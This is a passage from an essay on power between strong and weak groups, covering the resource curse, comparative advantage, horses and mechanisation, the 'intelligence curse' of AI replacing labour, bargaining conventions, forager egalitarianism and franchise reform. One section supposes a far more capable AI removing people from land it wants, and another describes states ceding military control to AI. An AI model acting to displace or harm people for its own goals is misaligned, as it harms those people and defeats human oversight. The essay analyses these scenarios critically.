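A ruler can also lose his need for people he already governs. Olson's settled bandit left his subjects part of their harvest because he wanted another harvest to tax the next year. A ruler with an oil field can pay his soldiers even if no one plants crops. Political scientists have spent decades testing whether governments with this kind of income are less accountable to their citizens.

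*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative, nontrivial effect on democracy. Other minerals show no such consistent pattern.

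The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in 2011. They followed countries as far back as 1800 and found that democracy did not decline as resource income rose. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this is true only until the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits. Governments nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers.

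They also criticised the practice of comparing each oil state only with its own past, because it leaves out a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

The estimated effect is not very large, and it depends on the year the analysis assumes it began. With a 1980 start, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score by 1 point over five years on a democracy scale from 0 to 100. With a 1984 start, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, where other research finds no effect. The post-1980 effect disappeared in one later reanalysis but survived in another that filled in missing data statistically.

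Some of the disagreement may come from treating all oil and all governments alike. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, point out that the theory is about easy profits, but most researchers measured sales. Using data on more than 3,800 large oil fields, they found the association with autocracy only where oil was cheap to produce. Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls left democracies unchanged, made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, and had almost no effect on deeply entrenched ones.

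The cleanest evidence comes from Brazil, where a formula based on location, population and world prices decides how much offshore oil money each municipality gets, and local politicians cannot influence the amount. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. These incumbents spent it on public jobs, administration and campaigns. This is a loss of accountability, but hardly neglect, because the mayors still needed votes.

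Rulers who do not face elections may still fear revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about AI, quotes a comparison of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both states had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' spending depends on the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a serious rebellion.

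### Why a better producer might still trade

Oil revenue funds a government but doesn't replace the rest of the economy. A far more capable group, unlike oil, might be better than the weaker one at every kind of work. Even that would not necessarily leave the weaker group with nothing to sell, as the economist David Ricardo showed in 1817. Under his theory of comparative advantage, trade depends on what each side gives up to make something.

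| | Tools made in a day | Sacks of grain grown in a day | Tools given up for each sack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in the stronger group | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Worker in the weaker group | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose they trade one tool for one sack. The stronger worker gets a sack by making one tool, whereas growing the sack herself would have taken as long as making two. The weaker worker spends the day growing two sacks, trades one, and ends up with a sack and a tool. Producing both himself would have taken a day and a half.

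The size of the gap makes no difference here. If the stronger group became a thousand times better at both tasks, growing a sack of grain would still mean making two fewer tools, and the group would still gain by buying grain. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this argument to AI in 2024. Computing power is limited, so using it for routine work leaves less for more valuable work. As long as that remains true, people could keep well-paid jobs that AI would do better, just as a surgeon still employs a secretary who types more slowly than she does. Thompson's case for the value of human work rests on the same theory.

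The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems. Each sack traded creates a joint gain of 1.5 tools, so the stronger group will not trade if transport, translation and quality checks cost more than that. The theory also shows only that trade will leave the weaker worker no worse off than he would be without it. In the example, he can grow two sacks a day without trading, but only if he has a field.

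Now suppose the stronger group can build as many machines as it likes, and each costs 4 sacks a day to run and can grow 10 on the same field. The weaker worker grows 2 sacks a day. A machine can grow that much for 0.8 of a sack, so no employer will pay him more than 0.8. If he needs 1.5 sacks a day to live, he will starve even though both he and the employer gain from the job.

His field has become more valuable, because the machine's owner could pay up to 6 sacks a day to use it. If the weaker worker owns the field, he can rent it out and live better than he did by farming. If he is a tenant, he can afford at most 0.5 sacks a day in rent, and the landlord will evict him. If he owns the field but seizing it would cost the stronger group less than renting it, he is in the same position as the tribes whose land the United States wanted.

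### What happened to the horses

Draught horses are a partial example of a weaker group losing its use to a stronger one. They kept their work when steam power first arrived, since goods still had to get to and from the railway station. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Motor vehicles and tractors then began to replace them, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million were left. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

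Clark's explanation, as in the example, is that a horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. American horses and mules had been eating the produce of more than a fifth of the country's harvested cropland, and farmers could put that land to better use. The United States has several million horses today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

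A horse is a poor model for a person in some respects. Horses cannot learn a new trade, and they built up no savings during a century of rising demand for them. People own houses, land and shares, and they vote. A worker whose wage fell to nothing could live on a small part of a much richer economy's output if she owned some of it or the government taxed it on her behalf. She would then be relying on property or political power rather than gains from trade. The horse comparison therefore refutes the claim that trade alone will keep people alive, but leaves open whether they could keep what they own.

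### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that if AI could do every job, most people would lose political power along with their wages. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. Such AI would remove the first reason. It would also weaken the second, because even an oil state needs soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

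Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse and expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because a government with oil has some reason to educate its people for when the oil runs out, and AI would not run out. They argue that a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to pay for schools, even though parents may still want human teachers. On wages, they cite the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues that a huge supply of artificial workers would shift income to the owners of capital and land, and that people cost more to keep alive than machines cost to run.

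The evidence from oil and mining supports only part of this. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. The two governments depend on resources to a similar degree, but their citizens live very differently. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and Caselli and Tesei's result suggests this matters. Citizens who control their government before AI takes over the work might be able to vote themselves a share of what it produces.

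But no oil state has tested what happens when a government no longer needs people to enforce its rule. Norway's police, soldiers and tax collectors are Norwegians, who could refuse to help a government that cancelled elections. A government with machines in those jobs would not need their consent. Drago and Laine propose to avoid this by building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, by giving individuals control of their own AI systems, and by strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their leverage.

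### Who escapes the permanent underclass

By 2026, people were discussing a cruder version of this future under the name "permanent underclass". The idea is that once AI does all the work, nobody without capital will ever be able to rise, so people should get rich first, preferably by owning shares in an AI company. Drago and Laine accept something like the premise. They expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage, because money will buy superhuman work in any field. Their best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and without social mobility.

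The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that the owners would not be safe either. Machines would do the work and the state would enforce property rights, but the shareholders would contribute nothing. In a serious war, a government that wanted their factories could take them. Olson's reason for a ruler to restrain himself would no longer protect even the rich, because AI systems would keep working for whoever owned them.

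Roman history is a partial precedent. Wealthy senatorial landowners in the western empire gained from the decline of free smallholders, many of whose descendants became tenants tied to the land. By the eighth century, however, power had passed from the senators to military elites and the church, and the old families had mostly joined these groups or disappeared.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* then applies the same reasoning to the government. Human officials sleep, forget things and decide slowly. A state that leaves military decisions to AI will beat one that waits for human generals to decide, so competition between states gradually removes people from control, even though nobody wants this.

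Each step depends on a condition that might not hold. Governments could build AI systems that refuse to carry out an illegal seizure. Rival states could agree to keep people in command, if each could check that the other was complying. In countries where millions of voters have pensions invested in shares, owners are also less isolated than the essay supposes. The essay concedes that comparative advantage might allow an economy with roles for both people and AI to outperform one run by AI alone, and it invites someone to make that case rigorously. As the example of the horses shows, the case would have to include a reason to expect wages that people can live on.

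### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A more hopeful argument starts from how species treat each other. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish, since swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating them. They ignore most plankton. On this view, relations between humans and a far more capable AI would probably also settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, even if the AI's goals conflicted with ours. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also easier to cooperate with us or get what it wanted elsewhere.

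A weaker party can be safe without being useful or dangerous, as long as leaving it alone takes little extra effort. This is a good reason not to infer hostility from power alone. Suppose an AI wants a site that people occupy. Removing them would take 6 units of effort, and using another site would take an extra 3. If the AI becomes twice as capable and both figures halve, it still prefers the other site.

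Counting species is a poor way to estimate the risk, however. Most species are safe from us because they live where we want nothing, and people were just as indifferent to the animals in the rainforests they cleared for farmland. People protect bees for a service that machines might one day perform. Going elsewhere does not always get easier as a group becomes more capable, because the group may also want more land and energy. It can easily avoid its neighbours while good sites are plentiful. Once it has used those up, moving to the next site might take 8 extra units of effort instead of 3, and removing the neighbours, which takes 6, becomes the easier choice.

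## Unfair conventions that nobody intended

The weaker groups described so far did badly because the other side could overpower them, close off their alternatives or do without them. Two groups can also settle into unequal terms when neither has such an advantage and nobody is trying to exploit anyone. People only need to learn from experience what members of the other group will accept.

Suppose a member of one group, the Blues, and a member of another, the Greens, have 10 units to divide. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) studies small games of this kind, which simplify one that John Nash devised.

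| | Green demands 4 | Green demands 5 | Green demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue demands 4 | 4–4 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Blue demands 5 | 5–4 | 5–5 | 0–0 |
| Blue demands 6 | 6–4 | 0–0 | 0–0 |

Three outcomes use up all 10 units: 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4. Each is an equilibrium. At 4–6, for example, a Blue who demanded 5 would get nothing, and a Green who demanded 5 would lose 1. A convention is one of several equilibria that people settle on because everyone expects it.

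The convention they reach depends on where they start. Suppose almost everyone demands 5, but some Greens demand 6. A Blue who demands 5 gets nothing from those Greens. If they make up more than a fifth of all Greens, she averages less than 4 and would do better to demand 4. As more Blues learn this, more Greens find that demanding 6 works, and the groups end up at 4–6. If fewer than a fifth of Greens demand 6 at the start, the Blues keep demanding 5, and those Greens learn to stop demanding 6. Game theorists call the set of starting points that lead to a convention its basin of attraction.

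Unequal conventions depend on people being able to tell the groups apart. When everyone looks alike, 5 is the only demand that uses up all 10 units if everyone makes it. The population can also get stuck with two thirds of people demanding 4 and one third demanding 6. Both demands then earn 4 on average, so nobody has a reason to switch, but two people who demand 6 get nothing and two who demand 4 leave 2 units unused. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) explains that models without groups usually end in equal sharing because it avoids this waste. When people can see which group a partner belongs to, a 4–6 split between the groups avoids the waste just as well.

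### Classes from meaningless markers

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated 100 people who differed only in a visible marker, dark for half of them and light for the other half. They met in random pairs and demanded 30%, 50% or 70% of whatever they were dividing. Each remembered what recent partners had demanded and which marker those partners carried. They usually made the demand that would have earned the most against past partners with the same marker as the current one, but chose at random a fifth of the time.

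Some runs ended in equal sharing. In one run, after 225 rounds, people shared equally within each group, but the dark group took 70% in meetings with the light group. The light group had learned to expect high demands from the dark group, which had learned that the light group would give in. Axtell and colleagues described another run as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". The dark group again dominated and shared equally among themselves, while members of the light group kept failing to agree with each other.

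They also showed that, when mistakes are rare and memories are long, a population that lasts long enough will spend most of its time at equal sharing. In the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, this happens because the unequal convention is a little easier to upset by chance. More than a fifth of one group must start demanding 6 to upset equal sharing. Only slightly more than a sixth of the Blues must demand 5 to upset 4–6, because Greens who demand 6 then average less than 5.

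But the wait can be extremely long. Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long the class system usually lasted, because it broke down too rarely even with ten people in each group. They noted that real people do not have a million meetings to find a better convention. The long-run advantage of equal sharing therefore does little to help people living under an unequal convention.

In *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019), unequal conventions are much more likely to emerge than equal ones, whereas the groups in Axtell and colleagues' model most often end up sharing equally. The results differ partly because of how unequal the possible terms are in each model. The next table shows what each demand earns on average when the other person is equally likely to make any of the three demands, as a newcomer might expect.

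| Possible demands | Lowest demand earns | Middle demand earns | Highest demand earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, newcomers do best to demand 4, and whichever group gets used to demanding 4 first gives the other a reason to demand 6. When the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, newcomers do best to demand 5. Slightly unfair terms can therefore arise more easily than very unfair ones.

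### A better fallback

If one group has a better threat point, more starting points lead to a convention in its favour. Suppose a Green gets 3 when a deal fails, while a Blue still gets nothing. Without this fallback, a Green would hold out for 5 instead of settling for 4 only if more than 80% of Blues were willing to accept 5, but the fallback lowers that threshold to 50%. Greens can therefore make demands that would be too risky for Blues, and Blues learn to expect them. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, found the same kind of disadvantage in a model of academic collaboration, where the junior partner has more to lose if the collaboration fails.

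In LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations (*Power by Association*, 2021), even one Green with the fallback makes it more likely that her whole group ends up with the better terms. Blues who meet her learn that Greens drive a hard bargain, and they treat Greens without the fallback the same way.

A convention can also cancel an individual's advantage. If all Blues have learned to demand 6 from Greens, a Green with a fallback of 3 still does best to accept 4. She would refuse only if her fallback were worth more than 4. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that something similar happens in marriages. Women who earn as much as their husbands or more still tend to do more of the housework, which a bargain based only on each partner's own resources would not produce.

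Real people may also make less use of a good fallback than these models assume. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had bargainers earn their fallbacks, some of which were worth more than half of the amount to be divided. People still responded to their bargaining position less than theory predicts.

### Minorities and slow learners

Being in a minority can affect the terms a group gets, even if its members are as capable as the majority and have the same fallback. Suppose that 2 Blues and 18 Greens meet at random. A Blue meets a Green in 18 of every 19 meetings, while a Green meets a Blue in 2 of every 19. Blues therefore learn about Greens nine times as fast as Greens learn about Blues.

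The philosopher Justin Bruner noticed that this can hurt the minority. If people can demand 4, 5 or 6 and begin by choosing at random, the Blues first learn to demand 4. By the time a typical Green has met several Blues, most Blues are demanding 4, so she learns to demand 6. Bruner found this effect in one kind of model, and O'Connor found it in another, simulations of learning from memory. When the possible demands were 4.5, 5 and 5.5, a large enough majority was almost certain to end up with the larger share.

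The effect reverses when the demands are 2, 5 and 8. In the early meetings, demanding 8 earns more than demanding 2, so fast learners are more likely to become demanding than submissive. The minority then has a slight advantage, although equal sharing is still the most common result. The advantage disappears if people dislike risk, because a guaranteed 2 may then be worth more to them than a one-in-three chance of 8. O'Connor also found that the minority does worse if people tend to make high demands the first time they meet an outsider. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90%, this tendency raised the majority's chance of getting 7 from about 20% to about 85%. An existing custom of giving the majority more had a similar effect.

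Biologists discovered the underlying mechanism first. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, species that evolve faster do better, as when a parasite keeps ahead of its host's defences. But Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species benefit from each other, the slower-evolving one may get the larger share of the benefit. In Thomas Schelling's account of the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Bergstrom and Lachmann argue that slow evolution similarly commits a species to its behaviour, which makes its threats credible.

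Whether slowness helps depends on the payoffs. Suppose each species can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both yield, they get *k* each. When a partner is equally likely to do either, insisting earns 1 on average and yielding earns (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is greater than 1, yielding is therefore better at first, so the faster species starts to yield and the slower one can then insist. If *k* is less than 1, the faster species starts to insist and gains the advantage. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) gives these conditions for Bergstrom and Lachmann's result.

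Veller and colleagues then studied much longer periods, in which rare mutations occasionally move the two species from one equilibrium to the other. Over these periods, having shorter generations no longer makes a difference, and the effect of population size reverses. When *k* is small, the larger population does better at first but worse in the long run. When *k* is large, the opposite happens. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards between partners can also change which side benefits. A group that learns faster than its neighbour may therefore gain or lose from learning faster.

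Better memory has a more consistent effect. O'Connor describes a model by the economist Peyton Young in which groups that remember more past bargains get better terms in the long run. A person who remembers five meetings may give in after two unusually high demands, whereas someone who remembers fifty will treat those demands as exceptions. The economist Edoardo Gallo found, both in theory and in an experiment, that groups whose members share information with more people have the same advantage. A group that is ahead in record-keeping and communication can therefore get better terms without threatening anyone.

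### Groups that do different work

Groups can also become unequal by specialising. Suppose that when a smith and a farmer trade, the smith gets 6 and the farmer gets 4, while two smiths or two farmers have nothing to exchange. If most Greens happen to be smiths and most Blues farmers, a Blue who took up metalwork would have little to trade with the Greens he met. He would see other Blues doing better as farmers and might go back, even though Greens would still earn more than he did.

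In a 2008 model by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, people copy those who earn the most, but they learn mainly from members of their own group. Lasting inequality of this kind can then develop even though everyone is trying to copy success. It is more likely when specialisation produces a larger surplus, when the groups learn less from each other, and when the specialists divide the surplus more equally. The last condition matters because Blues have less reason to copy the Greens if smiths earn only slightly more than farmers, so the division of labour is more stable.

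This differs from forced labour because no Green has to stop Blues from becoming smiths. The arrangement may leave both groups better off than without specialisation. But its stability depends on the groups staying apart. A better-off group could have a selfish reason to keep them apart, and if it closed its schools or workshops to outsiders, the convention would no longer be unintended.

### How an unequal convention can end

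The economist Samuel Bowles and his co-authors have asked why some very unequal arrangements last for many centuries while others do not. In their model, people sometimes depart from a convention on purpose to get better terms, rather than at random as in Axtell and colleagues' simulation.

If the convention gives Blues 4 and Greens 6, slightly more than a sixth of the Blues could end it by refusing to accept less than 5. But each Blue who refuses loses 4 in every meeting until the Greens change their demands. All Blues would benefit from the change, including those who never refused, so each would rather let others refuse.

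Tipping the convention can be harder for a larger group. Suppose that each Blue independently has a 5% chance of holding out at any given time. In a group of 12, at least 3 people must hold out at once to tip the convention, and the chance of this is about one in 50. In a group of 120, at least 21 must do so, and the chance is about one in two million. A large underclass whose members act separately may therefore remain disadvantaged longer than a small one. Its size would be much less of an obstacle if its members could agree to hold out on the same day.

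A rule can also change the terms without anyone having to hold out. If a law successfully forbids demands of 6, Greens do best to demand 5, and Blues soon learn that they can demand 5 too. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules as one of the best ways to deal with such discrimination. But someone needs enough power to pass and enforce the law, and the advantaged group may control the legislature.

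### Exploitation between identical learners

In the demand game, a disadvantaged person gets nothing if she asks for more. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) found that lasting inequality can also arise between two individuals with the same abilities who keep adjusting to each other. In every round, each individual can cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

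Each player's strategy consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other has cooperated and one for cooperating after the other has defected. Both players gradually change these probabilities in whatever direction earns them more. Depending on where they start, they may end up always cooperating, always defecting, or in a stable state where one cooperates more often than the other and earns less.

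Suppose Ben cooperates 45% of the time after Ann has cooperated, but only 7% of the time after she has defected. Ann averages 1.28 per round if she always defects and 1.35 if she always cooperates. She does best by cooperating about 60% of the time, which earns her 1.41. Ben then cooperates only 30% of the time and earns 2.92. If Ann cooperates 90% of the time after he has cooperated and 47% of the time after he has defected, Ben cannot earn more by changing his strategy either. Ann could punish Ben by defecting more often, but she would earn less against his current strategy.

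Under this learning rule, stable exploitation is possible only if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. With these payoffs, the gains are 2 and 1. If mutual cooperation paid 4.5 instead of 3, the first gain would fall to 0.5, and the players would end up either both cooperating or both defecting. When exploitation does occur, very small differences in how the players begin can decide which of them becomes the exploiter. Equally able players can therefore end up on unfair terms, even when both are free to change their behaviour.

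Repeated dealings can also protect fairness. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, studied pairs in which a proposer offers either half or almost nothing and a responder can demand either amount. Low offers and low demands are stable if each pair meets only once, but if the same two people meet many times, equal division can survive when the proposer offers what the responder demanded last time and the responder always demands half. The responder, who is the weaker party, has to be willing to lose a deal, as the weaker group in the game of taking and resisting had to be willing to fight.

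Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled two groups whose members can give something up to help someone else, and who see whether that person has a good or bad reputation. In the model, a minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority never helps anyone, though a majority can keep cooperating when the minority does not. This is probably because minority members deal mostly with the majority. Their reputations therefore depend mainly on how they treat the majority, and helping a member of their own group makes little difference.

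The rules for judging people also affect whether groups cooperate fairly. Smit and Santos examined 256 rules, including some that judge the same act differently depending on whether the two people belong to the same group. Some rules led to fair cooperation, while others led to cooperation that favoured one group. Fewer rules produced fair cooperation when simulated learners had to find their strategies by trial and error. If helping brought only small benefits, some learners also had to be cooperative from the start for fair cooperation to develop.

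### Do real groups behave this way?

Experiments give the models mixed support. O'Connor (2025) notes that people in bargaining experiments almost always split evenly. Most come from societies with norms of fairness, so they do not start with random demands. However, in 14 laboratory trials with 112 people in total, members of the smaller group ended up with less, as Bruner's argument predicts. This suggests that the effect can occur in people as well as in simulations, but a short game between strangers is very different from relations between groups over generations.

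Outside the laboratory, it is easier to show that unequal terms exist than how they arose. O'Connor cites studies in which car dealers made worse first offers to women and people of colour, and employers responded less favourably to CVs with female or black-sounding names. These findings are equally consistent with a convention that began by accident, with prejudice, and with a history of coercion. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* criticises the use of models of such conventions to explain sexism and racism in academic collaborations. It argues that the models in their present form lack strong support from their resemblance to real situations, from the experiments, or from their value as possible explanations.

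If groups differed only in a meaningless marker, each would be equally likely to get the better terms. Women would then have the better terms in about half of all societies with unequal conventions, which is not what happened. Some asymmetry must have favored men. Group size may explain women's disadvantage in professions they entered late, but it cannot explain it across whole societies, where women are about half the population. Unequal force or property is a more plausible explanation there.

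O'Connor acknowledges that models of free bargaining leave out much of the history of colonialism and white domination, in which people enslaved and killed those they ruled. What planters and workers had learned to expect cannot alone explain the wages of former slaves in Barbados, because the planters also had magistrates and trespass laws. The models are more useful for explaining why unequal terms might outlast such laws. If former masters still expect to get 6 and former slaves still expect to get 4, each side's experience will keep confirming its expectations. People may also enforce the old terms directly. O'Connor cites experiments in which people punished women more than men for making high demands, which gives women another reason not to make them.

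## Coalitions of the weak and avoidance of the strong

The Blues could end their unequal convention by holding out together, and Hobbes also expected the weak to join forces against the strong. People who cannot organise may still be able to avoid anyone who mistreats them.

### Foragers who keep would-be chiefs down

Chimpanzees have dominant males, and most farming societies have had chiefs or kings, but many nomadic foragers have had neither. Boehm (1999), an anthropologist who had studied both people and apes, offered an explanation in *Hierarchy in the Forest*. He thought foragers were no less ambitious than other people. In his account, people would like to dominate others but care even more about not being dominated, so the group combines against anyone who tries. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak jointly dominate the strong.

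When one member tries to dominate a group, the others usually start with mockery. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittled a hunter's kill, however fat the animal. One man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young hunter who brings in a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief. If a bully ignores ridicule, people may disobey him, shun him or move camp without him. In rare cases they kill him. Lee recorded one case in which a !Kung community ambushed a man who had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, the men and women stabbed his body with spears.

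Boehm thought weapons helped make coalitions of the weak possible. A large man usually beats a small one in a fistfight, but his size gives him little protection against a poisoned arrow. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, had pointed out that any Hadza man could kill any other with his hunting weapons, if necessary while the victim slept. Weapons also make it safer to attack as a group. A man with one spear can throw it at only one of ten attackers, so each runs much less risk than a lone challenger.

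Other explanations fit the same facts. Woodburn gave more weight to how such foragers live. They eat food soon after they get it, own little, and can walk to another camp when they dislike the company, so an aspiring chief has nothing to withhold from them. If he is right, these groups owe their equality to avoidance as much as to coalitions. The psychologists David Erdal and Andrew Whiten thought individual resistance could explain much of this equality without the whole group acting as a dominant body.

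Boehm's account also covers fewer people than it may seem. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011) quotes his claim that egalitarian politics is "highly predictable" wherever people live in small groups that run their own affairs. But on the Pacific coast of North America, foragers who stored salmon had nobles and slaves, and nobody knows how many prehistoric foragers lived this way. Even in egalitarian groups, the equality was often mainly among adult men. Men who together stopped anyone from ruling the camp could still dominate their wives, as in Hume's third case.

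### Why a ruling class might share power

A small band can mock its bully every day, but the poor of a large country can threaten their rulers only occasionally, when a bad harvest or a lost war brings many of them into the streets at once. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that this is why European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

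Suppose four fifths of a country's people are poor. In a year of unrest they can revolt, which would destroy about half the country's wealth and leave them with the rest.

| What happens | Each poor person gets per year | Each rich person gets per year |
|---|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing | 4 | 34 |
| The poor have the vote and tax the rich | 7 | 22 |
| The poor revolt | 6 | 0 |

The elite could try to keep the peace by paying each poor person 3, as much as a democracy would. But the poor know it would stop paying as soon as the unrest faded. Suppose unrest comes in one year out of ten and the poor have a discount factor of 0.9, so this year counts for a tenth of the total value and all later years for nine tenths. Payments of 3 this year and in a tenth of later years are worth 3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.57 a year. That brings the poor to 4.57, less than the 6 they could get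 by revolting. The vote is worth 7 because it lets them tax the rich in quiet years too. The elite therefore extends the vote and keeps 22 instead of nothing.

Frequent unrest makes reform less likely. If the poor can threaten revolution in eight years out of ten, payments of 3 in those years would bring them to 6.46. The elite can prevent a revolution by paying only 2.44, without giving up power. In this example, payments alone are enough to prevent a revolution if unrest comes in at least 63% of years.

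Just below that level, the elite has a reason to delay extending the vote. If unrest comes in one year out of five, the poor would accept payments now as long as they expected to get the vote at the next outbreak. But the elite would then have the same reason to delay again. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition about when the elite will choose each response, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on their correction.

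They thought the model explained a puzzle about Germany. Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, yet its rulers created a welfare state while the rulers of Britain and France extended the vote. German men over 25 did have the vote after 1870, but landlords controlled rural voting and the parliament could not appoint ministers. The example supports the model only if this vote gave workers no real share in power.

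Revolution is also easier in the model than it usually is in reality. Every attempt succeeds, the elite can never take the vote back, and the poor act as one. Acemoglu and Robinson reasoned that people would join the fighting because the winners could deny the spoils to anyone who stayed home. They acknowledged but set aside the problem that each person may hold back because she expects everyone else to do the same.

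### Riots and votes in Britain

Earl Grey, whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson cite this as evidence for their theory. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey. Grey also needed landowners' support, which gave him a reason to stress the danger of revolution, so the behaviour of voters is better evidence than his speeches.

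Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in the Swing riots. One general election took place just before the riots peaked, and the next, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many were within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

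That share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points, after controlling for earlier voting and local conditions. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so this would explain about 4.5 points, or a third, of the rise. Aidt and Franck put the figure at about half. When they compared similar constituencies, the share of reformers elected was about 14 points higher in those with more than one riot nearby than in the others.

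Riots might have broken out in places that were turning towards reform anyway. Aidt and Franck dealt with this by using travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, where the riots began before spreading along the main roads. Travel time helps to predict how many riots a constituency had, and should not otherwise have affected its vote. This method gives an estimate about five times as large, at 2.5 points per riot. The estimate would be too high if places near Sevenoaks had some other reason to change their minds in 1831. But neither distance from Sevenoaks nor the number of riots predicts the 1830 result, which makes the general finding more believable.

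Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In March 1831, before the second election, the House of Commons passed an earlier version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that rural riots had no effect on how members voted. Urban violence had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some members voted for reform because they stood to gain from it. Most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why haystack fires there worried them less.

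The Act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which extending the vote to only some of the people has no value as a promise of redistribution unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model could explain gradual reforms like this one.

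### Frequent unrest in Russia

The British studies test whether unrest leads to reform, but not whether frequent unrest makes reform less likely. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tests the second question using the zemstva, councils that Tsar Alexander II created in 1864, three years after he freed the serfs. The zemstva could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats landowners, urban property owners and peasants would have in each district. Peasants had about 41% of the seats on average, and more than half in only 8 of the 365 districts.

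Dower and colleagues measured unrest by the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a district had at least one recorded disturbance. Peasants had fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent. In a simple comparison, their share of seats was only about 1 percentage point lower in a fairly turbulent district (the 75th percentile) than in a fairly calm one (the 25th).

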